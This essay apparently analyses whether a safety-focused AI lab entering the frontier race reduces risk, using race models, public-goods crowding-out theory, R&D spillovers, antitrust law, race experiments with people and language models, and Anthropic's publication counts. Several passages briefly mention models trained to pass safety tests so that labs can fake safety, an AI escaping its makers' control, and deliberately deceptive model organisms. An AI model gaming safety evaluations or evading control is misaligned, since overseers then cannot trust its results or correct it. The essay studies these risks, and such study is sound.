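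These results don't give a break-even figure. The model has exactly two firms, so it can't represent a new entrant, and its parameters are illustrative rather than estimated from the industry. The speed of safety progress, g, is also the same whatever the firms spend, so the model can't represent a race that leaves safety research short, or research that spreads from one firm to another. An entrant's papers could be included only by assuming a higher g.

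### Safety papers that also make models more capable

The break-even calculation in step two assumed that a published method improves only safety. In one variant of the single-lab model, Gan drops that assumption and also counts each unit of safety computing power as a fifth of a unit of capability research. Under a rule with a safety share of 14.5%, the risk is 58.7%, compared with 58.1% without this side effect. The difference is small because the extra safety work makes capability research only about 2% faster.

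A single influential paper could do more than that. At the three-lab pace, finishing a month earlier raises the risk from 75% to about 77%. A published method that brought the finish forward by a month would need to remove about 6% of the danger over the whole period to offset that increase. If it removed 20%, it would be well worth publishing.

In Gan's game the labs might not finish earlier. Each lab slows down or speeds up until V equals the hurdle, and a method that makes capability research more productive for everyone doesn't change the hurdle. The three labs would still finish after 18 months and move the spare computing power to customers. Four or five labs at the 95% maximum would finish sooner, because they already want to go faster than they can. The three-lab result depends heavily on leaving customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs. A real lab gives up income for every chip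 it uses on research, so a method that makes those chips more productive could well lead it to do more research.

Publishing can also slow a race. If all the labs in Gan's model released their capability findings at once, they would settle at the jointly best pace. Full openness ends the contest for the prize and makes each lab account for all the danger its research adds, because that research advances everyone's systems. The risk then falls to about 6%, compared with 12% if the prize stopped depending on speed but the labs kept their research separate.

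A cautious entrant can't produce this result alone. If it publishes its capability findings and the incumbents keep theirs secret, the incumbents can still get ahead of it and of each other. Delaying publication also brings back part of the contest. A lab that holds a finding for one month before publishing raises its odds of beating a rival by about 8% if the finding gives it a month's lead while it is held, and a six-month lead raises them by 57%.

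Partial openness could still help if it made being first less valuable. With κ at half its calibrated value, three labs put 8% of their computing power into capability research, take 29 months, and face a 49% risk. That is slightly safer than two labs with the full κ, even if the third lab publishes no safety research.

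## Whether incumbents do less safety research when another lab publishes

The earlier steps assume that the entrant's research adds to whatever the incumbents already do. But a lab that can read good safety papers for free has less reason to pay for its own research, and if this crowding out is strong enough, the entrant's papers add nothing.

### How free research can displace paid research

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the standard model. Each person divides money between private spending and voluntary contributions to a public good, given what everyone else contributes. People care how much of the public good there is, but not who paid for it. For AI labs, the public good is safety research, and private spending goes toward speed.

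Suppose the incumbents together want 10 units of safety research. Each unit removes less danger than the one before, and they would not find an eleventh worth doing. If the entrant publishes 4 units, the incumbents still want a total of 10, so they cut their own research to 6. The total is unchanged, so nobody is safer, and the incumbents can spend what they saved on speed. The total rises only if the entrant publishes more than 10 units, because the incumbents then have nothing left to cut.

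The example assumes that the incumbents share their findings with each other. If two incumbents keep their work private and each wants 10 units, 4 published units let each cut its own research to 6. The industry then does 16 units of research, including the 4 published ones, instead of 20. Most of the lost work is duplication, but labs also lose some independent checks on each other's results.

The answer in step four would change if incumbents stopped their own safety research when another lab published. In that step, they had to learn about safety 1.7 times as fast to offset a third lab. An entrant that spent a quarter of its computing power on safety could have brought them to 2.1 times, if they used everything it published and kept up their own work. If they dropped all their dedicated safety research, they would reach only about 1.6 times, just short of the 1.7 needed.

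### What full crowding out requires

Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review the conditions for a related result, that moving money between contributors leaves the total unchanged. Everyone involved must be contributing both before and after the transfer. The same logic applies to taxes. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in their *Guest editor's introduction* to a journal issue on the 1986 article, note that taxing givers a fixed sum to supply the public good completely crowds out their donations. By this reasoning, if a government taxed the incumbents to pay for 4 units of safety research, they would cut their own by 4 units.

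If an entrant is funded by new money from investors, its papers leave the incumbents better off. The incumbents can spend less on their own safety research, though they may put a little of the saving back into it. Suppose each of two incumbents has a budget of 95 and wants total safety research to equal a tenth of the sum of its own budget and the research others supply. Each does 5 units, for a total of 10. If the entrant publishes 4 more, the total rises to only about 10.2, because the incumbents' cuts offset about 95% of the entrant's contribution.

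If the entrant takes its resources from the incumbents, total safety research can fall. When three ordinary labs rather than two share the same 190 units of resources, safety research drops from 10 units to 6.8, because each lab ignores the benefit of its research to its rivals, and now has more of them. A more careful third lab could bring the total back to 10 by spending about 16% of its budget on safety, but the incumbents would then do no safety research.

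These calculations assume that labs care only about the total amount of safety research. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) shows that this kind of assumption has untenable implications and calls for reexamining why people contribute. Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* tested the prediction of complete crowding out with a game in which a tax paid for part of the public good. Crowding out was incomplete, and players who paid the tax cooperated significantly more than the theory predicted. Andreoni takes this as evidence that people get some private benefit from contributing.

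AI labs have their own reasons to do safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that safety work is hard to separate from making a better product. A company that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a large advantage over its competitors, so labs will keep working on that problem whatever others publish.

The same article argues that labs neglect research on rare catastrophes because it brings no reliable advantage. If so, the entrant's work on catastrophes would displace little, because incumbents do little such research to begin with. Crowding out should then be strongest for work that incumbents fund mainly to avoid a shared disaster and can easily replace with someone else's.

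Uncertainty could lead incumbents to cut their safety research by more or less than the entrant adds. Barbieri and Malueg find that when contributors have private information, crowding out can be one-for-one, less than that, or more. An incumbent might overestimate what the entrant will publish and cut its own research too much.

### When research leaks to rivals

Crowding out concerns how a lab responds to receiving free research, which is separate from how it responds when its own research leaks. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, model two firms that do research to lower their production costs and then compete for customers. If a firm does x units of research and its rival does y, the firm's cost per unit of output falls by x + βy, where β is the share of the research that leaks.

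In the formulas, each firm does less research as β rises. The table uses illustrative values. Before any research, the highest price a customer would pay is 100 above the cost of production, and the cost of research rises at a moderate rate.

| Share that leaks (β) | Research per firm if they compete | Research each firm can use if they compete | Research per firm if they plan it together |
|---|---|---|---|
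| 0 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 12.5 |
| 0.25 | 25.7 | 32.1 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 0.75 | 18.3 | 32.1 | 29.5 |
| 1 | 14.3 | 28.6 | 40.0 |

When everything leaks, each firm does half as much research as when nothing does and ends up with the same amount of usable knowledge.

Planning research together leads firms to do more of it only when more than half of it leaks to rivals (β above 0.5). A firm's research hurts its rival by making the firm a tougher competitor, but the part that leaks helps the rival by lowering its costs. Above 0.5, the help is larger than the harm. Firms that plan together take this into account and do more research, although they still compete for customers. In a correction to the article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) add that generic research done before product development probably leaks more than work on a specific product. Much general alignment research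 is generic in this sense, so the bottom rows are the most relevant to it.

These figures assume that both firms' research leaks equally, but a cautious entrant may publish everything while an incumbent publishes nothing. As an illustration, I solved the same equations for that case. The incumbent does 42.9 units of research, up from 28.6 when neither firm's research leaks. The entrant does 7.1, and its profit falls by 60%. The entrant's published research lowers the incumbent's costs, so the incumbent sells more, and any further saving applies to more sales.

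Publishing research that improves products can encourage rivals to do more research of their own, and the lab that publishes has the most reason to cut back. Publishing research that prevents disasters discourages the incumbents' own work, because each danger the entrant removes leaves them less to work on. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin call their own analysis "very partial", and it doesn't include disasters, so it applies more to the entrant's commercial position than to safety.

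### Research that others need expertise to use

The models above assume that firms can use published research without doing any of their own. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) dispute this in *Innovation and Learning*, arguing that firms do research partly to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. Economists call this ability to learn from others absorptive capacity. If a firm needs its own researchers to understand a rival's results, spillovers may lead the industry to do more research. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, describe firms' research efforts as complements, meaning that each makes the other more worthwhile.

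Suppose the incumbents in the first example instead value each percentage increase in their safety knowledge equally, and so choose 10 units of research. If the entrant's 4 units simply add to theirs, the incumbents cut their own research to 6 and the total stays at 10, as before.

Suppose instead that each unit of research the incumbents do lets them use 0.4 units of the entrant's. Raising their own research by 1% still raises their total knowledge by 1%, as it did before the entrant arrived. They therefore keep doing 10 units of research and end up with 14 units of knowledge, so the entrant's research crowds out none of theirs.

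The effect of publication on other labs' safety research depends on what is published. A finished filter that blocks dangerous answers needs little expertise to install, so a lab that adopts it may close the team that was building its own. An interpretability method usually needs people who can adapt it to the lab's own models, find out why it fails and judge whether to trust the results, so a lab without such a team gets little from the paper.

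As step two showed, the race gets safer only if the leading lab can use the entrant's method, which is a reason for the entrant to publish code and clear instructions. But the easier the method is to use, the less an incumbent needs its own safety team. The entrant may avoid some of this problem by releasing not only finished products but also tools that help other researchers do their work.

### Why a lab that wants to win would publish

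A lab that publishes a useful method may help its rivals win. Whether it should publish anyway depends on how much it fears a disaster caused by one of them. The race model can express this trade-off as an illustrative condition.

Let q be the entrant's chance of winning, s its safety level and e its enmity. If a rival wins, it avoids disaster with probability p. The entrant's expected payoff is then

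q × s + (1 − q)(1 − e)p.

Suppose that publishing raises p by an amount m, after allowing for everything rivals do in response, and lowers the entrant's chance of winning by d. Publishing is worthwhile if

(1 − q + d)(1 − e)m > d × (s − (1 − e)p).

The left side is the value of making a rival's victory safer, and the right side is the loss from giving up some victories to a rival that is less careful or that the entrant would rather not see win.

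Suppose an entrant has a 10% chance of winning, a safety level of 0.9 and an enmity of 0.25. Its rivals avoid disaster half the time, and its method would raise that to 55%. By the condition, it should publish unless publishing lowers its chance of winning by more than 6.9 percentage points. If its enmity is 0.75, it should accept a loss of only 1.5 points. At an enmity of 1, it gains nothing from a safer rival, so it should publish only if publishing doesn't lower its chance of winning.

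An entrant with a good chance of winning has less reason to share, because its rivals win less often and making them safer is worth less. A lab with an enmity of 0.25 and a 50% chance of winning should give up at most 3.8 points. A lab that publishes freely as an outsider may therefore become more secretive as it catches up, even if its founders' values don't change.

The condition also fails if m is negative, which could happen when rivals spend a safety gain on speed, as in step three. Crowding out also reduces m. But d could be close to zero, or even negative if publishing helps the lab attract researchers and customers. d is probably smallest for research on rare catastrophes, if such work gives labs as little competitive advantage as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests.

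Even a lab that cares only about profit may have reason to make its rivals safer, because an accident at one company can damage all of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses nuclear power as an example. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies realised that they were "hostages of each other" and set up an effective system for policing themselves, with federal regulators as a check. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had no part in the accident.

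### Who pays for the research

A lab may be happy to publish a discovery it has already made, but the research has to be funded first. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that competing companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, partly because of spillovers and partly because the work needs large spending up front. As evidence of neglect, the article cites reports of labs rushing tests for dangerous capabilities and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey does not show why there is too little of this work.

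Public grants are the usual remedy. The article also proposes a law requiring labs to insure against catastrophes, perhaps through a mutual insurer that they own together. The article's author works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. A mutual insurer would have reason to fund research that lowers the risk for all its members, and no lab could benefit from the results without paying its share. But it would be unlikely to pay for entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its members' current products. A cautious entrant might, if its founders cared about more than the commercial return.

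Grants and matching funds could also keep incumbents contributing. Faias and colleagues describe a case in which one person pays for a public good and two others pay nothing. If each of the two gives the contributor a dollar, and the contributor spends enough of the money on the good, all three can be better off. Incumbents could similarly pay a specialist lab to do safety research for everyone, although each would prefer to let the others pay.

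### Joint research and antitrust law

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's example with full spillovers, where each firm benefits from all of the other's research, the firms do almost three times as much research if they plan it together as they do if they plan it separately. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, most joint safety research by AI labs would probably be lawful in the United States, but uncertainty about antitrust law can still deter it.

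American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Testing each other's models and sharing reports of accidents would probably pass. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. An agreement to pause development is much riskier, because a court could treat it as a plan to restrict output.

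The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already requires courts to judge joint research contracts under the rule of reason, and labs that notify the government can limit their damages. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. In December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines' safe harbours would have helped frontier labs little, since one of them required the partners to have no more than 20% of the market. A bill that the Law Reform Institute was drafting in 2025 would exempt exchanges of information meant to reduce the risks of frontier models.

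Open publication avoids most of the antitrust difficulty of collaborating on safety research, because antitrust law on collaboration applies to agreements, and a lab that publishes on its own initiative has not made one. But a lab acting alone can't stop its rivals from cutting their own safety research. The rivals would have to promise to maintain it, and someone would have to check that they did.

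### Sharing in exchange for restraint

A lab could trade its knowledge instead of publishing it freely. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies such a bargain between two states racing to build transformative AI. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The bargain is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so, though critics worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology.

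Paying the laggard to stop, without sharing knowledge, doesn't work as well. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it has no reason to keep paying, and the laggard can foresee this. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and resume racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour it. When the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. *The IAEA Solution* also shows that the bargain doesn't require perfect monitoring by either side.

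This suggests that publishing everything has a drawback for a cautious lab, because it can't later withhold a published method from a rival that refuses to slow down. The drawback is small for pure safety research, which a lab would usually want its rivals to have whatever they do. It is larger for knowledge that also makes systems more capable. Stafford and Trager model technology sharing in general, with no separate investment in safety.

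A new lab is also more likely to be the laggard than the leader. It could offer not to build frontier models in return for access to an incumbent's models for safety research. It would then add its research without adding racing pressure. But antitrust law is a greater obstacle for companies than for states, and such a deal might look like an agreement to divide the market. In its charter, OpenAI similarly promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building AGI and start assisting it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* warns that keeping this promise could break antitrust law.

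## When rivals match a lab's safety instead of undercutting it

Founders of cautious labs hope that rivals will raise their own standards, the opposite of crowding out, once one company has shown that a safer lab can succeed. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*, a page about the company's purpose, lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among its seven values. Anthropic wants to keep setting the industry's standard for safety and security so that other developers have to compete to meet it. The page also says, without evidence, that "the market agrees".

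### How one lab could pull the others up

Anthropic has two arguments for competing at the frontier, and only one is about influencing its rivals. The other is in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, where it calls its position a "calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic argues, safety-focused labs should be at the frontier rather than leave it to developers who care less about safety. That argument could hold even if no rival changed its behaviour.

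A race to the top depends on rivals matching a lab's safety practices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that the company can start such a race by the way it competes in the market. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic was the first lab with a responsible scaling policy, a promise of stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous, and that others followed within months. In a transcript on The Singju Post, he says that rivals have often followed Anthropic's lead, but "Not always", and that Anthropic sometimes follows theirs.

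A careful lab could have this effect in several ways, the simplest of which is sharing its safety methods. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei openly shares Anthropic's work on interpretability and on constitutional AI, which trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers using a written list of principles. Rivals who adopt such methods give up less speed for each unit of safety, which is the fall in c from step two.

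Customers and staff could also reward safety. A bank may prefer the model least likely to leak its data, and a talented researcher may refuse to work for a careless company. Regulators may require a practice once one lab has shown that a company can adopt it and stay in business. Amodei has said that all three would push other companies to follow a safer lab. Unlike cheaper safety methods, these pressures work only if people outside the labs act.

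### A reward for each unit of safety

The race model can include these outside rewards with one more term. The extension below is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose each unit of safety still takes c off a lab's score but also brings back m, because safer labs earn more money for computing power or hire better researchers. The net cost of a unit of safety is then c − m, and the leader's safety level from step two becomes

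s = Δ / ((c − m)e),

with a maximum of 1. If m is at least c, a lab loses no speed by being safe, so full safety is every lab's best choice whatever its rivals do. If m is smaller, labs still undercut each other, but they stop at a higher level.

With a capability gap Δ of 0.2 and an enmity e of 1, the leader's safety level is as follows.

| | Cost (c) | Reward (m) | Net cost | Leader's safety level |
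|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Safety 25% cheaper | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Reward only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The cheaper method alone raises safety by a third, and the reward alone doubles it. Together they raise it to 0.80, more than the 0.53 that multiplying the two effects would give, because a reward of 0.5 covers half of a cost of 1 but two thirds of a cost of 0.75. The entrant's papers therefore raise safety more in an industry whose customers already care about safety.

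When e and μ are both 1, the reward also counts towards the cut of about 25% in the cost of safety that offsets a third lab in step two. A reward of 0.25 would be enough without any published research, or 0.15 if the entrant's methods make safety 10% cheaper.

The effect of a safety reward depends on who can earn it as well as on its size. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader starts at a safety level of 0.40. A reward of 0.5 raises that level to 0.80 if both labs can earn it, but lowers it to 0.27 if only the runner-up can, much as the level fell in step two when only the runner-up adopted a new method. A cautious entrant in second place could lower the leader's safety in this way if customers see it as the only safe lab and ignore improvements at other companies. A race to the top requires customers to reward any lab that becomes safer.

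The incentive for safety is stronger when customers switch between labs, because a customer who moves to the safer lab raises its score and lowers its rival's. With two labs, if each unit of extra safety moves 0.25 points from the less safe lab's score to the safer lab's, the gap between them changes by 0.5. The leader can then run at the same safety level as it would if each unit added 0.5 to its own score and left its rival's unchanged.

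Regulation can enter the model as a fine or a legal minimum. A fine of m for each missing unit of safety works exactly like a reward of m, because it takes the same fixed amount from every lab and gives back m for each unit of safety. At an enmity of 1, an unregulated runner-up drops all its precautions, and a leader 0.2 ahead runs at a safety level of 0.2. A legal minimum of 0.3 keeps the runner-up at or above that level, so the leader can run at 0.5 without losing. With e and μ at 1, a minimum of about 0.08 is enough to offset the arrival of a third lab.

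A legal minimum for safety has no effect if the runner-up already meets it. With the same gap and an enmity of 0.5, the runner-up's safety level is 0.2. A minimum of 0.15 therefore changes nothing, while a minimum of 0.3 raises the leader's level from 0.4 to 0.5. An entrant that wants to help through a legal minimum has to show that a practice stricter than its rivals' current one is workable, and a government then has to act on it before the race ends.

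### Whether outsiders can see safety

Customers can reward only the safety they can see. If a lab's visible record reflects half of any real improvement, a reward of 0.5 for visible safety is worth 0.25 per unit of real safety. In the first example, this lowers the leader's safety level from 0.40 to 0.27, or from 0.80 to 0.40 if safety is also 25% cheaper. If customers can see none of the improvement, the reward has no effect.

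Customers notice within days if a model invents facts or leaks data, but nobody learns from ordinary use whether a much more capable successor would escape its makers' control. Rewards from customers may therefore improve everyday reliability without changing the risk of catastrophe.

Labs can also fake safety, with impressive reports or tests that their models have learned to pass. Suppose faking a unit of safety costs f, which is less than m. Every lab then makes itself look fully safe. A lab with real safety s fakes the remaining 1 − s and collects the whole reward. Adding a unit of real safety saves it only the f it would have spent on faking, so the net cost of that unit is c − f. The incentive for real safety is the reward or the cost of faking, whichever is smaller.

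With a reward of 0.5 and a faking cost of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.22 instead of 0.40, although customers still pay the full reward. Doubling the reward to 1 leaves the safety level at 0.22, but raising the faking cost to 0.3 lifts it to 0.29. In an industry where it is easy to look safe, better inspection therefore raises safety more than stronger customer demand does.

The entrant's research could raise or lower f. An interpretability method may let an outside auditor check a company's claims about its model, which makes faking harder. A published safety test may make faking easier if labs train their models to pass it.

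Some published models include a simple form of observability. *To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, assumes that outsiders may catch an unsafe team in any round, and that the team then earns nothing from sales in that round. In the paper's example, the prize for finishing first is 10,000, and the market for current products is worth 4 a round. If the race takes 100 rounds at safe speed, an unsafe team facing a safe one earns an average of 150 a round from the prize and 2.4 from sales, so it would lose less than 2% of its income even if it were caught every round. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.015 a round, and a team caught every round would lose almost all its income.

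The comparison is a problem for the race-to-the-top argument. The people who most want a cautious lab usually think that AGI is close and the prize is enormous, and customers have the least power over a lab's choices under those conditions.

### When one lab's restraint slows the others

A lab might also set an example by openly holding back. In the race model, the effect depends on the lab's rank. Suppose three labs have skills of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and e is 1, so the leader's safety level equals its lead of 0.1. If the second-place lab credibly commits to almost full precautions, the leader's nearest threat is the lab with a skill of 0.7. The leader can then slow down and raise its safety level to 0.2. Restraint by the second-place lab always widens the gap between the labs still trying to win, so it never gives the leader a reason to speed up.

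If the leader holds back instead, the other two race each other, which can backfire, as step one showed. When skills are drawn at random, the gap between those two is equally likely to be smaller or larger than the leader's old lead. In Gan's model, the effect of one lab's pace depends instead on the size of the prize relative to what each lab keeps anyway, as in step four.

In all these cases, the cautious lab's restraint doesn't depend on what its rivals do. A lab could instead promise to stay careful only as long as its rivals do, which would give them a reason not to speed up. Game theorists have studied such strategies mostly in repeated games, where each player can react to what the other did in the last round.

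### How safe conduct spreads through a population

*To regulate or not* examines when safe behaviour spreads by imitation. In its simulations, 100 teams race in pairs and tend to adopt the strategies of teams that earn more. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. An unsafe team moves u times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability p of losing everything.

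In a short race, sales hardly matter, so the payoffs can be counted as shares of the prize per round. A safe team gets 1/2 against another safe team and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets u(1 − p) against a safe team and half of that against another unsafe one. Two thresholds follow:

- All the teams are better off safe than unsafe if 1/2 is more than u(1 − p)/2, which means p > 1 − 1/u.
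- Safe conduct tends to spread if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents. This requires 1/2 to be more than 1.5u(1 − p), which means p > 1 − 1/(3u).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, safety spreads on its own. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads, and the teams earn more that way. Between the two, every team would be better off if all were safe, but imitation makes them all unsafe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there. Teams that copy their opponent don't shift either threshold in a short race.

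More competitors make the dilemma zone larger, because a bigger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. If every possible number of unsafe rivals is equally likely, the same calculation gives an upper threshold of 88% with three teams and 92% with four. So a new team makes it harder for safe behavior to spread, unless it always acts safely and others imitate it.

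In a long race, sales matter more than the prize, and safe teams do well. Han and colleagues find that when the risk is small, teams in such a race can be too careful, as measured by their own average earnings. That measure leaves out harm to anyone outside the race, so it is of little use for judging danger to the public.

A few teams committed to safety can change how the others behave if they are well connected. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put the same game on networks, where each team races and copies only its neighbours. On a grid where every team has four neighbours, the results were almost the same as when everyone met everyone. On networks with a few highly connected teams, unsafe behaviour was much rarer. In a long race among about a thousand teams, making the best-connected team permanently safe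 was usually enough to make the whole population safe. A short race required more permanently safe teams, and when there were too few, giving them extra funding or speed did not have the same effect.

Well-connected teams have this influence because they add up their winnings from many races, and their neighbours copy high earners. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's winnings by its number of neighbours, most of the advantage disappeared.

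The leading AI labs all compete with one another, which looks more like the evenly connected case. A cautious lab would be a hub only if many smaller developers competed with it and imitated it. New entrants usually start with fewer such connections than the incumbents. The simulated teams also imitate mechanically, whereas a lab's managers can work out what they stand to lose from a rival's choice.

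### What people did in a race game

Experiments can test whether people match a rival's safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. A safe player earned 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe player earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one.

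The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The company in front won 100, or the two shared it if they were level. A winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which it had played unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players could see their opponent's past choices, progress and accumulated risk, so the game had none of the observability problems above.

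About 340 of the 471 recruits finished, and the main analysis covers 2,888 choices. Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. People played unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 60% as with 90%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. People in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, played unsafe more often.

The results that bear on a race to the top come from exploratory analysis. Players' odds of choosing unsafe were more than twice as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. This held in several versions of the main analysis. In the preregistered statistical model, which allows for some pairs being more unsafe overall than others, the odds were only about a third higher, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

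The evidence that falling behind makes players unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, a larger lead instead raised the odds of another one. The players tempted to stop playing safe were those who had fallen behind by doing so.

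If both patterns are real, restraint by a cautious company should make its rival less inclined to take risks, because the rival sees a safe choice and also finds itself ahead. But the cautious company is under strain, because it has to keep making safe choices while it falls behind.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a company that starts safe and then copies a rival that is always unsafe falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. It earns 16.6 and never wins the prize. If it had been unsafe from the start, the two would have tied, and its expected payoff would have been 27.2 with a maximum risk of 60%, but only 6.8 with a maximum risk of 90%. Starting safe and copying is therefore the better reply to an unsafe rival only when the danger is very high.

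Domingos and Han find the same pattern when they let simulated players imitate successful strategies. The best strategy is always playing unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, starting unsafe and then copying the rival at 60%, and starting safe and then copying the rival at 90%. The last result depends on the loser keeping what it has earned, which it couldn't do if an unsafe winner's disaster destroyed both companies.

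### The same game with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the players. Both researchers from the original study contributed, so this isn't an independent check. The main comparison covers seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 60 player records for each. The table compares four of them with people. Its last column gives the weight of the opponent's previous move among the five pieces of information that a statistical model used to predict later choices.

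| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the opponent's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |

The three Google models made the unsafe choice 73% to 83% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost as often as people were, but its opponent's moves hardly influenced it. The 43% for Claude Opus 5 is misleading, because that model almost always played unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when it was high. Its opponent, a copy of the same model, did the same, so the opponent's last move mostly reflected the level of risk.

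Whether a rival matched safe behaviour varied from one model to another, and small changes in the instructions could matter more than the race itself. When Pham and colleagues told models how willing to be to take risks, the share of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the boldest description than under the most cautious. They also tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time.

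Other races had three, four or five companies, which is closer to the entrant's situation. In these, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of rivals. But the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, and there was no matching two-player race, so these figures can't isolate the effect of adding a competitor.

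## What is known about a real case: Anthropic

Anthropic is the closest real match to the cautious entrant. According to an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, several of OpenAI's safety researchers left to start Anthropic as a more safety-conscious company, and most of an early $580 million came from people who believed in that aim. Anthropic therefore took staff from a competitor, but it also brought new resources into the race, since much of its money would probably not have gone to an incumbent. Nobody has measured the net effect on risk. The public record covers what Anthropic published, what rivals copied and what the companies promised, though much of it comes from Anthropic or from people with strong views about it.

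### What Anthropic publishes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) counts technical papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, such as work on interpretability, oversight and tests for dangerous capabilities. It does not count capability research or papers on hallucination.

| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
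| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2026, to May | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 |

Alibaba has four papers, and xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have none. Anthropic published 36% of the 127 papers and nearly half of those from 2025.

The yearly figures allow a rough check on crowding out. Between 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's count rose by nine and the combined count of the other three companies in the table fell by nine, from 28 to 19, which is consistent with one-for-one crowding out. But those three companies published 15 papers in the first five months of 2026, a pace of 36 a year, while Anthropic's pace hardly changed. The numbers are so small that a few delayed papers could produce either pattern.

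Another count puts Anthropic lower. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, and labelled 2,328 of them as safety papers. Google DeepMind researchers are authors on 107 of these, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. The count misses preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, so it is a poor guide to Anthropic's output.

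Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* looks at the proportion of each lab's publications that concern safety. Up to 2025 it fell steadily at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. The drop at Anthropic would fit the earlier prediction that a lab shares less as its chance of winning grows, but the evidence is weak. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate site that the analysis seems to have missed. Another objected that labs publish little of their work on frontier language models, so no one can tell from public documents how much of it is about safety.

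The subject of a paper also matters. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts by topic 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Better ways of training models on human feedback accounted for 39%, interpretability for 24%, robustness for 13% and safety evaluations for 11%. One paper was on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise misaligned to study them. None were on controlling an AI system that may be working against its makers.

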